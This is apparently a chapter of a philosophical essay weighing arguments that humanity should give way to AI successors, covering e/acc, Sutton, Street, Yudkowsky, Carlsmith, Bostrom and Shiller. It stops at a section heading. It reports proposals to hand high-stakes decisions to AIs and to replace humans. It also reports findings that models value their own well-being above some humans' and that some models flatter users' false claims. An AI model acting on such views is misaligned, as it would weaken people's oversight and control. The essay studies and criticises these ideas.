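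The universe has grown more complex so far, as a nearly even gas has turned into galaxies, planets and forests. But on Adams and Laughlin's timetable, the stars will go out, and planets and dead stars may eventually dissolve. The physicist Sean Carroll compares this to milk mixing into coffee. The two separate layers are simple to describe, but they form intricate swirls as they start to mix and end up a uniform beige. Disorder increases throughout, while complexity rises and then falls. Anyone living during the rise could easily mistake it for a permanent trend.

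Another way to find a trend is to measure how fast things use energy for their weight, as the American astrophysicist Eric Chaisson does. The Sun gives out about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, and a person at rest uses a little over 1 watt per kilogram, thousands of times as much. But a mouse uses several times more per kilogram than a person, so if this measured how advanced something is, mice would be more advanced than humans.

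### What the physics of dissipation implies

The claim that physics favours ever more energetic civilisations rests on dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England. England proposes that matter with a steady outside supply of energy may, under some conditions, settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and releasing it as heat. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* places this hypothesis at the core of the e/acc movement. Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and converts it to more entropy. They treat life, intelligence and capitalism as successive results of this principle.

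Part of this is ordinary physics. The second law of thermodynamics states that the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Living things can become more orderly as long as they make their surroundings more disorderly, for example by giving off heat. But the law doesn't set how fast entropy must increase. It allows a library to burn down and release the energy in its books in an afternoon, and it also allows the books to last for centuries.

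The word "exponentially" comes from a more recent result. For a process that takes place in surroundings at temperature T:

P(process)/P(reverse process) = e<sup>Q/kT</sup>

Here Q is the heat the process releases and k is a constant of nature. The more heat a process releases, the less likely it is to run backwards (a dropped egg, for example, doesn't reassemble itself).

This formula compares a process with its own reverse, not with other processes. A process that releases 10kT of heat must be about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, and one that releases 20kT about 485 million times as likely. But the first could still have a one in ten chance of happening within an hour and the second a one in a billion chance, provided that their reverses are rarer by those factors. The process that releases more heat would then be far less likely to happen. To know which futures are likely, we would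 need to know much more about the routes that lead to them.

England's hypothesis adds something to the formula, but it applies only to some kinds of matter under some conditions. It doesn't imply that markets will grow or that minds will become more intelligent. If the aim is to dissipate energy, minds are also hardly needed. The Sun radiates about twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses. The Moon, which has never had life, turns about nine-tenths of the sunlight that reaches it into heat. The Earth absorbs only about seven-tenths, though it radiates its heat at a lower temperature, which produces more entropy per unit of heat.

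It is also unclear why anyone should want to speed up dissipation. A nuclear war would turn a great deal of free energy into heat very quickly. An e/acc supporter would answer that a growing civilisation would use more in the long run. That is probably true, but people don't oppose nuclear war for the sake of producing more entropy in the long run.

### Whether the trend will continue past humans

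A real trend can still stop. Children grow for about eighteen years, and nobody expects them to go on until they reach the ceiling. So the second premise needs a reason to think that something will carry the trend beyond us. Sutton supplied one when he gave Patel four reasons why "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable":

- No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree about how it should be run.
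- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepts all four claims. The first shows that stopping AI development would be difficult, but countries with no common government have agreed to give up some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals. Sutton could reply that those chemicals had cheap substitutes, and that an agreement on AI would have to last more or less forever. The second and third hold only if civilisation survives long enough to finish the research. The fourth fits the history of humans and chimpanzees better than it fits human societies, where the cleverest people rarely rule.

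Sutton's conclusion is also broad enough to include "augmented humans". If our great-grandchildren improve their own memories and live for three hundred years, that would count as succession, even though nobody would have been replaced. Succession in this sense could therefore be almost certain even if it is very uncertain whether machines will displace people.

Even people who believe in a cosmic trend disagree about where it leads. The futurist John Smart thinks that networks become smaller, denser and more inward-looking as they grow more complex. He expects advanced civilisations to retreat into something like black holes, while Schmidhuber expects them to fill the galaxy. They extrapolate from much the same history, and at least one of them must be wrong. It would be hard to support the universe's next stage without knowing what it is.

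### Whether what comes next is better

The English biologist T. H. Huxley, who had spent decades defending Darwin, attacked the third premise in his lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893). He had no doubt that evolution had produced our moral feelings, but he observed that it had produced our immoral ones too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". We therefore can't decide whether to encourage a tendency by looking at its history.

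Huxley thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" had misled people, because "fittest" sounds like "best". The fittest are whatever survives in the conditions of the time. If the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, writes that evolution "makes progress by burying its many mistakes", but the only mistake evolution eliminates is failing to leave descendants. By that standard, smallpox was very successful until doctors intervened.

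Huxley concluded that ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process instead of imitating it. Critics objected that humans and their ethics are part of the same process. He answered that a gardener is as natural as the weeds but still has to pull them up, and decides which plants are weeds by what he wants to grow.

#### Moore and Russell

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer taught that conduct becomes better as it becomes more evolved. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected that "more evolved" doesn't mean "better". We can understand that one way of life is more evolved than another and still wonder whether it is better, which we couldn't do if the two phrases meant the same thing.

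Moore noticed that Spencer also believed pleasure is what makes conduct good. On that view, more evolved conduct is better only if it brings more pleasure, so Spencer needed evidence that it does. Evolution would then be at most a sign of what is good, as a full car park is a sign of a good restaurant.

Moore's argument about meaning has a weakness, because two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. "Water" doesn't mean "H₂O", for example, but water is H₂O. Some moral realists think goodness could likewise turn out to be a natural property. But they would still need a reason to identify goodness with continuing a trend rather than with, for example, the well-being of creatures that can feel, and the trend's size or age would not be such a reason.

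Bertrand Russell objected to revering nature's power, the attitude behind the premise. In "A Free Man's Worship" (1903), the early essay that Williams criticized, he compared people who do this to worshippers who bow down before their gods without asking whether the gods deserve it. If power is bad, he wrote, "let us reject it from our hearts". Being certain that a power will win doesn't by itself give us a reason to support it. This point doesn't depend on what Russell wrongly assumed about a cosmic measure of importance.

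#### A trend towards suffering

Suppose scientists discover that the universe has a firm tendency to produce suffering, with each stage containing ten times as much as the last and no extra happiness to offset it. The tendency is as old as the stars, every law of physics supports it, and the next stage will be a race of machines that suffer more intensely than any animal could. If whatever continues a cosmic trend deserved our support, we should build those machines and embrace them with courage and pride. But almost everyone would think we should do whatever we could to prevent them.

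The example has some basis in fact. Pain didn't exist until creatures that could feel had evolved, so the history that led to intelligence also led to agony. Someone who thought pain was what mattered could describe the same stages as a long decline.

Even if the real trend is towards intelligence and knowledge, as a defender of the argument will say, the reason to support it is that they are good. We would have the same reason to promote them if the universe tended the other way. A doctor doesn't stop treating a patient when she learns that most people with the disease get worse. One reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes a similar point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that it is the will of the universe that her body should feed younger living things.

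This makes the argument about whether our successors would have better lives, which doesn't require the universe to be heading anywhere. The direction might still matter as evidence, if things that win in the long run tend to be good. Several writers give reasons to think they do.

#### Reasons to expect a good outcome

Smart believes that networks become more ethical and empathic as they become more complex. He points to Steven Pinker and other writers who argue that people have become less violent over the centuries, but he admits, "There is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs." Even if the historical claim is right, it concerns one species that had already evolved to care about its companions. A more complex network of another kind might have no such feelings to extend. The belief that intelligent beings would discover moral truths raises the separate questions of whether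 such truths exist and whether knowing them would change how anyone behaves.

Moravec thinks that machines and former humans in space would mostly be decent, because beings who live for ages and remember everyone they deal with have good reason to protect their reputations. But this gives them much less reason to be kind to beings who have nothing to offer them. He forecasts that a being that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and writes that this may be the routine fate of humans who stay too long on Earth.

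Beff Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry that intelligence without consciousness might take over. They suppose, without offering evidence, that consciousness appears once intelligence is great enough and that unconscious "zombies" would lose out to conscious rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) contrasts robots that have their own hopes, art and philosophy with an unconscious machine that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The machine could be just as good at capturing energy as the robots. If it won, the trend towards faster use of energy would continue, but everything of value might be lost unless someone was still alive elsewhere.

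They also argue that if all our ancestor species had feared new branches, we would never have existed. That is true, but we are glad our ancestors branched because we think human life is good. The same process produced the worm that causes river blindness, and nobody thinks that is a reason to welcome the worm.

Sutton doesn't rely entirely on the trend. According to NUS News, he has called the outcome an "unalloyed good", but he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. Patel said that if a future generation of humans were Nazis, we wouldn't be comfortable handing them power just because they were human. He compared Sutton's openness to change with that of a Russian who disliked the tsar and supported revolution without asking what kind. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, and added that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. These are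 good standards, but they don't come from the four stages of the universe, since the change from dust to stars wasn't voluntary.

#### What inevitability would leave to decide

If succession is inevitable, it will happen without anyone's support. At most we could make it come sooner, and judging by Ord's figures, we would gain little by hurrying. If it isn't inevitable, people can decide whether to allow it, and they need some reason other than its inevitability.

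Sutton could answer that he is mainly recommending an attitude. When something is certain to happen, pride may be healthier than dread, just as it is sensible to make peace with growing old. But making peace with something is different from thinking it good. Someone who has accepted that she will die can still want to live as long as possible, and she needn't see her death as an improvement.

### Whether humanity's worth would lie in passing the trend on

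Even if all three premises are true, and some later beings will be much better than we are, the conclusion doesn't follow. We would have a reason to help them, and our help would have great instrumental value, but our lives wouldn't lose the other value they have. A teacher whose pupil wins a Nobel Prize has helped bring about something greater than anything she did herself, yet her friendships and her love of music are still valuable.

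To reach its conclusion, the argument needs a further premise, that a stage is worth nothing apart from what it leads to. That premise has the same fault as the idea that each generation exists only for the next, since a last stage would make the whole series worthless. Teilhard avoids this problem because he thinks union with God is good in itself and never ends. Someone who believes in the trend but not in God can say that later stages are good in themselves because they contain so much thought or happiness, but human lives already contain some of both, so they would have some value in themselves too.

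The stages in Sutton's list also differ in whether anyone is harmed when one gives way to the next. Dust lost nothing by becoming the first stars, because nothing is good or bad for dust, but a woman who has to die so that a machine can use her share of the sunlight loses the rest of her life.

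## Whether human values are a draft of better ones

Anyone who says that what comes after humanity would be worse must judge it by human standards, the only ones people have. Someone who welcomes the change can reply that those standards are only a draft of better ones.

If moral realism is true, a successor's values might be closer to the moral truth than ours. Our values would be provisional, like an early estimate of the distance to the Sun. The Sun was a definite distance away before anyone measured it, and astronomers on another planet could have found the right figure first.

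If realism is false, there is no such figure to find, and values can be better or worse only by the standard of values someone already holds. Ours might still be provisional, but more like the first draft of a novel. The novelist cuts a chapter because it falls short of the book she wants to write, and her idea of that book may change as she writes. If a stranger turned her manuscript into a thriller, she would have no reason to call it an improvement unless the change served something she cared about.

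### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Suppose first that realism is true. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, could easily surpass humans at ethics to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well. But he added that its designers would have to choose its original goals, because it could be good at ethics without caring about it.

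A swindler may know that it is wrong to empty a widow's bank account. He may even understand her conscience better than she does, which is how he knows what lies will work. Philosophers called internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive to avoid it, while externalists hold that someone could make that judgment and have no such motive.

The dispute makes less difference to the question about successors than we might expect. An internalist would say that a machine unmoved by moral considerations doesn't really make moral judgments. But the machine could still work out which acts are wrong more reliably than any human, and do them anyway.

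Followers of Kant think that reason requires us to be moral, so a fully rational being would act morally. If they are right, a machine that knew the moral truth but wasn't moved by it would be irrational in one respect. It could still be very capable in others, like a brilliant chemist who knows she should stop smoking and doesn't. So a moral realist who expects our successors to have better values has to show both that they would find the moral truth and that they would care about it.

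### Street's argument against trusting our values

The American philosopher Sharon Street doubts that creatures like us could find such a truth at all. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues that realists can't explain how evolved creatures came to hold values that are mostly true. Her reasoning has five steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
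2. Either this influence had something to do with the independent truths that realists believe in, or it didn't.
3. If it didn't, our values match those truths only by luck, and most of them are probably wrong.
4. If it did, the explanation would have to be that ancestors who grasped those truths left more descendants. But there is a better scientific explanation of why we value what we do.
5. So realism leaves us either with values we can't trust or with bad science.

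To support the first step, Street lists judgments that people in most cultures share, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should return kindness. She then points out that we could have held opposite views, such as that danger to our lives is a reason to go ahead, or that a person's generosity is a reason to punish them. Creatures with such values would have walked off cliffs and attacked their own young.

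Street thinks natural selection shaped tendencies simpler than opinions, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and that these tendencies shaped the judgements people make when they reflect. She doesn't claim that genes determine our opinions. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, the moral views we reach on reflection would probably be different too. She admits that the evolutionary story is partly speculative and presents her conclusion as conditional on it.

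Street compares the third step to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by chance. A realist may answer that people can also steer, because they reflect on their values and correct them. Street replies that this is like cleaning dirty materials with dirty tools, because we can test a value only against our other values, which selection also shaped.

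The fourth step responds to Parfit's suggestion that evolution may have selected humans for responding to reasons, as it selected giraffes for long necks. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. A hand jerks back from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect, because these links between situation and response are useful. Our sense that we should return favours is another useful link. It would have helped our ancestors just as much if it weren't true, so we can explain why people have it without mentioning moral truths.

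#### Replies to Street

*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the idea that moral attitudes evolved to track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it fail. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain claim about value is true, and the other side if the claim is false. He concludes that evolution gives them no new reason for doubt in either case.

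Pain illustrates how a reply of this kind can work. If pain is bad, selection made us right about it by making us hate it, even though selection has nothing to do with truth. But a realist has to rely on her judgment that pain is bad to show that the judgment is reliable. We also have to use our eyes to check our eyes, but leopards are part of the best explanation of why our ancestors saw leopards, whereas if Street is right, the objective badness of pain is not part of the best explanation of why they hated it.

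The course notes *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describe another common response to Street, that her argument proves too much. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to *believe* something. If that undermines realism about reasons for action, it should also undermine realism about reasons for belief. What we have reason to believe would then depend on our attitudes, which many philosophers find absurd. Someone persuaded by Street could accept that conclusion, or argue that judging evidence badly threatens survival in a way that misjudging moral truth does not.

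If Street's argument succeeds, it also undermines the hope that our successors will correct our moral mistakes. A machine that learned its values from human writing would inherit whatever is wrong with ours. One whose values came from competition between companies would be no more likely than we are to have found the moral truth. A realist could hope for a successor with a better way of finding it, but we could decide whether to believe that successor only by using the values that Street says we can't trust.

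Street takes all this as a reason to reject realism. If things are valuable because of our attitudes, it is no surprise that creatures whose attitudes evolved can often tell what is valuable.

### Values that include standards for their own revision

Antirealists can still say that people make mistakes about value. Street gives the example of a view on which what you have reason to do depends on what you would judge in reflective equilibrium. You reach reflective equilibrium by adjusting your particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. On this view, you may have a reason that you don't recognise because you haven't done the adjusting.

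Suppose 70 people in a village of 100 see nothing wrong with boiling octopuses alive. Sixty of them hate needless suffering but believe octopuses can't feel pain. The other ten don't care whether they can. If everyone learns that octopuses do feel pain, opposition rises from 30 people to 90, although nobody has acquired a new basic value. The sixty can say their old view was a mistake by their own standards. The remaining ten have learned the same fact and still don't care. Their neighbours can condemn them and forbid the practice, but most antirealists would not say the ten have failed to notice a fact.

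In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, turned this kind of revision into a proposed goal for a superintelligence, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he wants the diamond he thinks is inside. The diamond is in box B, so helping him means giving him box B. Similarly, a smoker may crave a cigarette but wish he didn't, and the machine would take that wish into account.

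The machine would start from every living human, count them equally, and act only where their improved wishes agree. It would also protect animals, or machines that can feel, if people would want that once they knew more. People might even decide, on reflection, that a different way of counting was fairer.

The procedure assumes that people would end up with a fairly definite set of wishes. But a student might read a powerful essay on animal suffering, become a vegetarian and read everything afterwards with that in mind. If she had started with an essay on the value of tradition, she might have ended up with different wishes while being just as well informed and consistent. An antirealist may have to accept that her original values permit either result, and so are a draft of more than one possible set of values.

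### A council in 1500 and a counter of grass

If a council of the most respected people in Europe had been able to fix human values forever in 1500, they would probably have locked in the beliefs that it is right to burn heretics and wrong for a wife to disobey her husband. We are glad they didn't have that power, and people in 2500 may be equally glad that we could not make today's values permanent.

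This gladness is weak evidence that values have improved, because we judge the council by our own values, and its members would have been appalled by ours, beginning with our tolerance of unbelief. Every generation that keeps its own values will prefer them to those of the past. Better evidence of improvement is that people who held the old values could follow some of the arguments for changing them. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Spanish priest, held Indigenous people in forced labour until 1514. He gave them up after studying a passage of scripture that he had always accepted, and spent decades making a case against their enslavement that at least some of the council would have understood.

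Imagine a descendant of ours, a million years from now, who cares only about counting blades of grass. (The American philosopher John Rawls invented a man with this hobby for a different purpose.) She is far more intelligent than we are, but she has no friends and isn't curious about why grass grows. Her values came from ours through thousands of small changes, and each generation was content with its own. If later values were always better, hers would be a great improvement on ours, which few people could believe.

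A realist can say she has lost sight of the truth, though he has to admit that he might be the one who has missed something about grass. An antirealist can say that no sequence of changes *we* would endorse leads from our values to hers. Neither needs to say that her life is worthless. If she enjoys counting, that is worth something, but less than everything that has been lost.

The council was wrong to think that values should never change, and the grass counter's ancestors were wrong if they thought any change would do. How the change happens matters. People who give up a value because they learned a fact, or because it conflicted with something they cared about more, have a reason they could have explained to their earlier selves. People have no such reason if their values drifted because certain habits spread faster than others.

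### Yudkowsky on how easily value is lost

Yudkowsky thinks we should expect something like the grass counter if we stop trying to shape the future. In *Value is Fragile* he claims that any future without a detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth".

His best-known example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one perfect experience and replay it until the end of time. An intelligent being needn't share that dislike. Suppose a woman moves to a new city and wants only to eat the best possible dinners. She tries restaurants until further searching isn't worth the trouble, then goes to the best one every night. Curiosity has helped her, but only as a means. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a separate value, which evolution happened to give us.

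Yudkowsky thinks leaving out other values would be just as disastrous. A mind might feel as if it were making discoveries and helping friends without doing either, or a machine might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky imagines an opponent who finds this narrow-minded and asks why a galaxy full of creatures nothing like us shouldn't find great value in goals of their own. He replies that he would be delighted by such a galaxy, and by creatures whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but that the wish for a strange and wonderful future is itself a human value. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to bring such a future about. He argues that we need some criterion of what is better in order to change for the better, and that this criterion exists only in our brains.

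The last claim goes too far, since other animals share some of what we value. For instance, caged mink with nothing to do will investigate almost any new object, which looks very much like boredom. Another intelligent species might well have friendship and play. The claim is more plausible about machines, which don't share our ancestry.

Whether value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks also depends on how different goods combine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a civilisation has 100 units of effort to divide between pleasure and variety, and that the true value of the result is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. Three machines each get as much as they can of what they were built to pursue:

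| What the machine pursues | Pleasure | Variety | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct measure | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A measure that gives pleasure 60 per cent of the weight | 60 | 40 | 49 |
| Pleasure alone | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out variety destroys all the value, as in the boredom example, but getting its weight slightly wrong loses only 2 per cent of it. If the true value were instead the *sum* of pleasure and variety, even the machine that ignored variety would score the full 100. So Yudkowsky's examples show that some omissions could destroy all value, but not that every small error would.

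The AI researcher Katja Grace makes a related point, which the American philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Human faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet machines that learn to draw faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A machine that learned about human values from examples might likewise get most of the important features roughly right.

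### Carlsmith on distrusting other people

Carlsmith asks why the distrust should apply only to machines. If a small difference in values ruins everything once a powerful mind pursues its goals to the limit, then we should also look at how much human values differ.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences that had no connection to reality. Yudkowsky uses these outcomes to illustrate the loss of all value. Similarly, utilitarians who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible would agree about nearly every charity with utilitarians who care only about reducing suffering. With unlimited power, though, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share several stations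 and then separate, so the choice of line matters only if you travel past the last shared stop.

Carlsmith describes the idea that people might agree after enough reflection as a convenient claim about human psychology that nobody has yet defended. The argument for distrusting other people's values could also apply to those of your future self, since reading a book or falling in love next year might change your values slightly. Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that only you, as you are now, could safely rule the universe.

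Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith takes it as a sign that the question is badly posed. He thinks it would be frightening for *any* single being to gain complete control of the future and push its values to the limit. Human societies have always relied on courts, elections and rivals who can resist, as well as on shared values. He adds that a balance of power isn't enough if nobody in it cares about anything good, so a galaxy shared peacefully by staple-makers and paperclip-makers would not be much of an improvement.

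A reader of Carlsmith's essay disputes that adding powerful beings with other values must make things worse for us. The reader points out that population growth also adds people with other values, and doubts that life would be better with 800 million people than with 8 billion. The comparison holds only while the newcomers can't easily do without us. More people means more doctors and inventors, who have to trade with everyone else, but beings who needed nothing from us would have little reason to bargain with us.

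Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, treats this sort of distrust partly as a matter of temperament, which a personal tragedy or an encounter with nature's brutality can produce. He also explores a more hopeful attitude to the universe, which he calls "optimistic cosmism". Carlsmith, in another essay in his series, points out that our own values include tolerance and helpfulness towards those who differ from us. People who want human values to influence the future may therefore want that future to have room for beings who don't share them.

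### Norms from elsewhere in the universe

If humans are not alone, the values of other beings may also bear on what humans should do. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a 2024 draft, Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. These might be advanced civilisations, gods, or beings running our world as a computer simulation. Part of his case is that the universe may be infinite. The host's members might have norms for dealing with one another, as countries have the Geneva Conventions, and we might have reason to respect those norms even if we never meet anyone who follows them.

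One reason is prudence, since powerful beings could treat us, or things we care about, according to how we behave. Bostrom thinks this could work even across distances no signal can cross. If these beings can predict what creatures like us will do, they can make their own conduct depend on the prediction, and we can take that into account.

He also suggests three moral reasons:

- The norms might be part of what morality *is*, so that moral truths are partly truths about what the cosmic community has agreed or would agree.
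- We might owe it to others to respect their wishes. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it.
- The host might know better. If there are independent moral truths, Bostrom sees no reason to think that our species would be better than the average member of the host at discovering them, especially since the host knows more about nearly everything else.

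Bostrom concludes that we should make any superintelligence we build a good "cosmic citizen", which respects these norms and doesn't insist on getting its own way. If the reasons for following the norms are prudential, he expects it to comply, because it would be clever enough to see them. If the reasons are moral, it might need moral motives too, since it could know what is right without caring about it, a problem he described in 2006.

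If the norms are part of morality, the original dilemma leaves out a possibility. Human values could be a draft of something real that lies beyond humanity but still depends on somebody's attitudes. But it is hard to see why those attitudes should have authority over us. If the most successful civilisations had wiped out all the others and agreed never to quarrel over the spoils, their agreement might prevail on the largest scale, but it wouldn't make the killing right.

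The train compartment comparison better supports a modest duty of consideration, because the other passengers have to breathe the air. Bostrom also compares us to house guests and new immigrants, who should follow the local rules. But nobody chose to enter the universe, whereas a guest agreed to come in and can leave.

The suggestion that the host knows better is the most interesting for a moral realist. By Street's reasoning, evolution would have pushed every species' values away from the moral truth, but each in its own direction. If a thousand species with unrelated histories had all arrived at the same moral view, that would be some evidence that it was true, though not conclusive, because living in groups may favour the same habits everywhere. Any social species would probably come to value returning favours, whether or not there was a moral truth about them.

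We don't know what any such norms require. Bostrom recommends imagining how things would look to a disinterested observer, much as Sidgwick did, and keeping resources in reserve until we know more. Both ideas are sensible, but we would be using human judgment to guess what the host thinks.

### Handing decisions to machines that reflect on morality

Some writers hope to build better moral judges. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (June 2026), a utilitarian blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think hard about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments.

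He would not do it yet. The machines would first have to show that they weren't hiding other aims, were good at philosophy and were willing to revise their values. They would also need stable preferences, great intelligence and a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. He argues that such machines could be more virtuous than people, think better and decide faster.

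His main argument concerns how much we could lose by getting ethics wrong. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being. On a critical-level view, an extra life makes an outcome better if its well-being is above some threshold and worse if it is below. Suppose the threshold is 10, and a civilisation creates a trillion people with a well-being of 1 each. On the total view, this adds a trillion units of value. On the critical-level view, each person counts for 1 − 10 = −9, so it makes things worse by nine trillion units. Philosophers haven't settled which view is right, and a mistake about it could waste most of the value the future could have.

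If moral realism is true, Bentham's Bulldog expects reflective machines to find the correct view and create something close to the best possible world. If it isn't, he wants them to find a compromise between the views people would hold after reflection. Suppose half of humanity would accept the total view, 30 per cent would think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and 20 per cent would accept a critical-level view. The machines would act like a parliament with seats in those proportions. He guesses that such a compromise would be worth less than a tenth of the best world, and that a future without such guidance would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise.

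The guidance that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, has a similar structure. Anthropic hopes Claude will follow the true, universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow whatever consensus would emerge from humanity's moral traditions as they develop in ways that people endorse. If there is no such consensus, it should follow the ideals in the document itself, as people committed to them would refine them.

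#### Objections to the handover

One objection Bentham's Bulldog considers is that the machines' conclusions would be alien to us. He replies that values will drift and make the future alien anyway, unless we fix our present values for ever, which would be like letting the ancient Egyptians decide for everyone. He also proposes a deal in which humans keep control of the solar system and the machines decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

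But values can change in more than one way, as the examples of the council and the grass counter suggest. A future we reached by steps we understood at the time might look as strange to us now as one machines had chosen for us, but people would have had their own reasons for each step. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if you would want something after careful reflection, you have a reason to pursue it now, just as you have a reason not to drink poison you mistake for water. This argument is persuasive when you do the reflecting yourself, but less so when a machine does it and tells you what you would have concluded.

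Another objection is that humans should take advice from wise machines but keep the final decision. Bentham's Bulldog answers that giving an amateur a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play. He adds that people often ignore moral advice even when they believe it. For example, many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. However, we know that Carlsen is better because he wins, and ethics has no equivalent of winning. Bentham's Bulldog grants that ethics is harder to check than many other subjects. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether the machines are better at philosophy than the best humans, but a persuasive machine might pass that test without being right.

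He also worries that a company or government could use the handover to seize power. He suggests that governments could require leading AIs from several companies to agree on a plan before any handover. This is close to the balance of power that Carlsmith describes. The agreement would be reassuring only if the AIs had reached it independently.

### Whether the values of AI systems converge

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They swapped the order of the options to reduce the effect of wording. Then they fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility, μ, and some random variation around it, σ. The probability that a system prefers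 outcome x to outcome y is:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. For example, if x has an average utility one unit higher than y and both have a σ of 0.5, the system should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

The choices of larger models fitted this pattern better. The largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three that the researchers sampled. Mazeika and colleagues then compared each model's list of 500 utilities with the other models' lists. The more capable two models were, as judged by a test of general knowledge, the more similar their utilities tended to be, which the researchers call utility convergence.

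Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models agree because they learned from much the same text. If so, their agreement isn't independent evidence for a realist's hope that they are closing in on the moral truth. Their shared values aren't encouraging either. Their political views cluster together, and GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

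Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their preferences had reversed, which bears on whether machines would keep revising their values. Larger models were more averse to large reversals, but the researchers stress that this doesn't mean present models resist attempts to change them. They retrained one model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias. If a few researchers can rewrite a model's values, those values are unlikely to be the ones that all intelligent minds must reach.

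All these figures come from making models choose between A and B, and those choices may not predict what a system does. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the largest models picked the option with the highest estimated utility a little over 60 per cent of the time.

*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how models behave, not which outcomes they prefer. The large models from nearly every major developer were about equally good at abstract reasoning, but some went along with a user's false statements much more readily than others. On a scale where 1 means that a model never went along with them, Claude Opus 4.1 and one of Meta's Llama models scored 1.00, and Grok 4 scored 0.25.

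## The case for giving way to better successors

Successionism is the view that humanity should, or may rightly, give way to better successors. Its most careful defence starts from most people's belief that we should care how well future lives go, and doesn't rely on any cosmic trend. Machines might have better lives than ours even if they understood morality no better than we do.

### Shiller's argument

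Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should eventually replace itself with artificial creatures. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the faults that spoil human lives, such as ageing and cruelty.
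3. So artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans, and make better use of the same land, energy and materials.
4. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future lives much better, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to us would be low.
6. So once people can build such creatures, they should bring humanity to an end and give its resources to them.

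Shiller mostly assumes his claims about technology. He offers only a short argument about consciousness: if artificial parts can do everything neurons do, then machines with the right structure would behave as we do, and it would be hard to deny that they feel as we do. Our faults come from evolution, which favoured bodies that left descendants, whether or not they were pleasant to live in. That is why people get sore joints, want things they can't have and mistreat outsiders. A designer needn't copy these faults, but may find it harder to choose a mind's character than Shiller supposes. Mazeika and colleagues found that language models valued lives in different countries very unequally, though presumably nobody wanted them to.

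Shiller rules out forcing replacement on people, and he doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have the company of their artificial descendants as well as one another. He claims that replacement is the "good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but not that it would be wrong for people to go on having human children. He finds it about as plausible that we should also replace all the other animals on Earth, because so many of them have desperate lives.

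#### Why future people's identity makes a difference

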